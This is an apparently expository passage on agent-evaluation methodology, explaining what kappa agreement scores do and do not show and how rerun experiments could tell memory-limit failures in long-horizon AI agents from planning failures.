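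### What the agreement scores mean

Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs to check whether people could apply the seven causes consistently. Their agreement, measured by the kappa statistic, was 0.61. Agreement between the model judge and one expert was 0.84, also on 40 runs.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of runs on which the two labels match. Pₑ is the share that would match if each person assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when one label is very common. For example, two people who each labelled a random 95% of runs as planning errors would agree on about 90% of all runs.

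Suppose each expert chose "planning error" for 60% of the runs and four other labels for 10% each. Then

Pₑ = 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40

With this mix, a kappa of 0.61 means the experts agreed on about 31 of the 40 runs, and 0.84 means about 36. With only 40 runs, the experts' true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

The judge's higher score doesn't show that it was more accurate than the experts, because it may have interpreted the categories in the same way as the one expert it was compared with. Wang and colleagues also say that a run can have several causes at once, but the usual form of kappa assumes one label per run, and they don't say which form they used.

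Even perfect agreement between labellers wouldn't show that the labels are right. Two people might label logged runs from a mixture of T-maze agents, some with perfect memory and some with none. If both label every run that skips the side room as a planning failure and every other run as a success, their kappa is 1. They would still be wrong about the agents with no memory, because both rely on the same incomplete log.

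### When a goal drops out of the context

HORIZON gives different diagnoses for two similar failed runs. In both, the agent has to find the total of a cancelled order and visit the Video Games section of a shopping site. It reads the correct total, $365.42, but doesn't report it before going to Video Games, and later returns to the order page. HORIZON attributes one failure to an early mistake that built up, and the other to the agent losing the total from its working memory.

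In this constructed example, one run can be labelled as either a memory failure or a planning failure. A user asks a coding agent to speed up a program that produces sales reports, without changing the format of the reports. By step 40, the conversation is too long for the model's input window, and the software removes the oldest messages, including the one with that instruction. At step 42, the agent reads the code of a second program that relies on the existing format. At step 45, it switches the reports to a faster format, and the second program stops working.

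One annotator could call this a memory limit, because the instruction was no longer in the input. Another could call it a planning error, because the agent had just seen the code that its change would break. Both labels would fit the log. HORIZON's rule for labelling example runs wouldn't decide between them. Once a problem with the environment has been ruled out, the next step is to check for violated instructions, which would make this an instruction failure. If nobody noticed the violation, the label would depend on the "nearest cause", and the two annotators could still disagree about what that was.

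Before the instruction disappeared, the agent could also have copied it into a file, much as the forgetful T-maze agent looks at its cue extra times. An annotator might count the failure to copy it as a planning error too, even though copying matters only because the agent's memory is limited.

A more detailed log would settle part of the disagreement. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task takes, the amount of text a model can process at once, and whether the system keeps information between steps. A full transcript of the sales-report run shows that the user gave the instruction, but not whether the model still received it at step 45. To find that out, the developer has to save the exact input at each step. If the instruction was missing, the log still wouldn't show whether the agent would have followed it.

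To test that, an experimenter could return the files and conversation to their state just before step 45 and run the agent again, 20 times in each of three versions. The first changes nothing and shows how often the agent avoids the mistake by chance. The second restores the missing instruction, as an oracle condition would, and the third adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Suppose the agent keeps the old format in 2 runs with no change, 3 with the irrelevant sentence and 18 with the instruction. The missing instruction would then explain most of the failures. If the agent kept the format in only 4 runs with the instruction restored, most of the failures would have some other cause.

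A fourth version could omit the instruction but state that the second program needs the old format. If this also prevented most of the failures, either the instruction or a better prediction of the consequences would have been enough, so neither memory failure nor planning failure alone would fully explain them.

The same reruns could test the labels. An experimenter could take 50 failures labelled as memory limits and 50 labelled as planning errors, and restore the lost information in each. If the labels are accurate, this should prevent more failures in the first group. If it helped both groups equally, the labels would be a poor guide to fixing the agents, even if the annotators agreed on them. The check is especially important if developers also train agents on such labels. Chen and colleagues warn that training and evaluation signals may share assumptions about what counts as progress,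 so a mistake in one could go unnoticed in the other.
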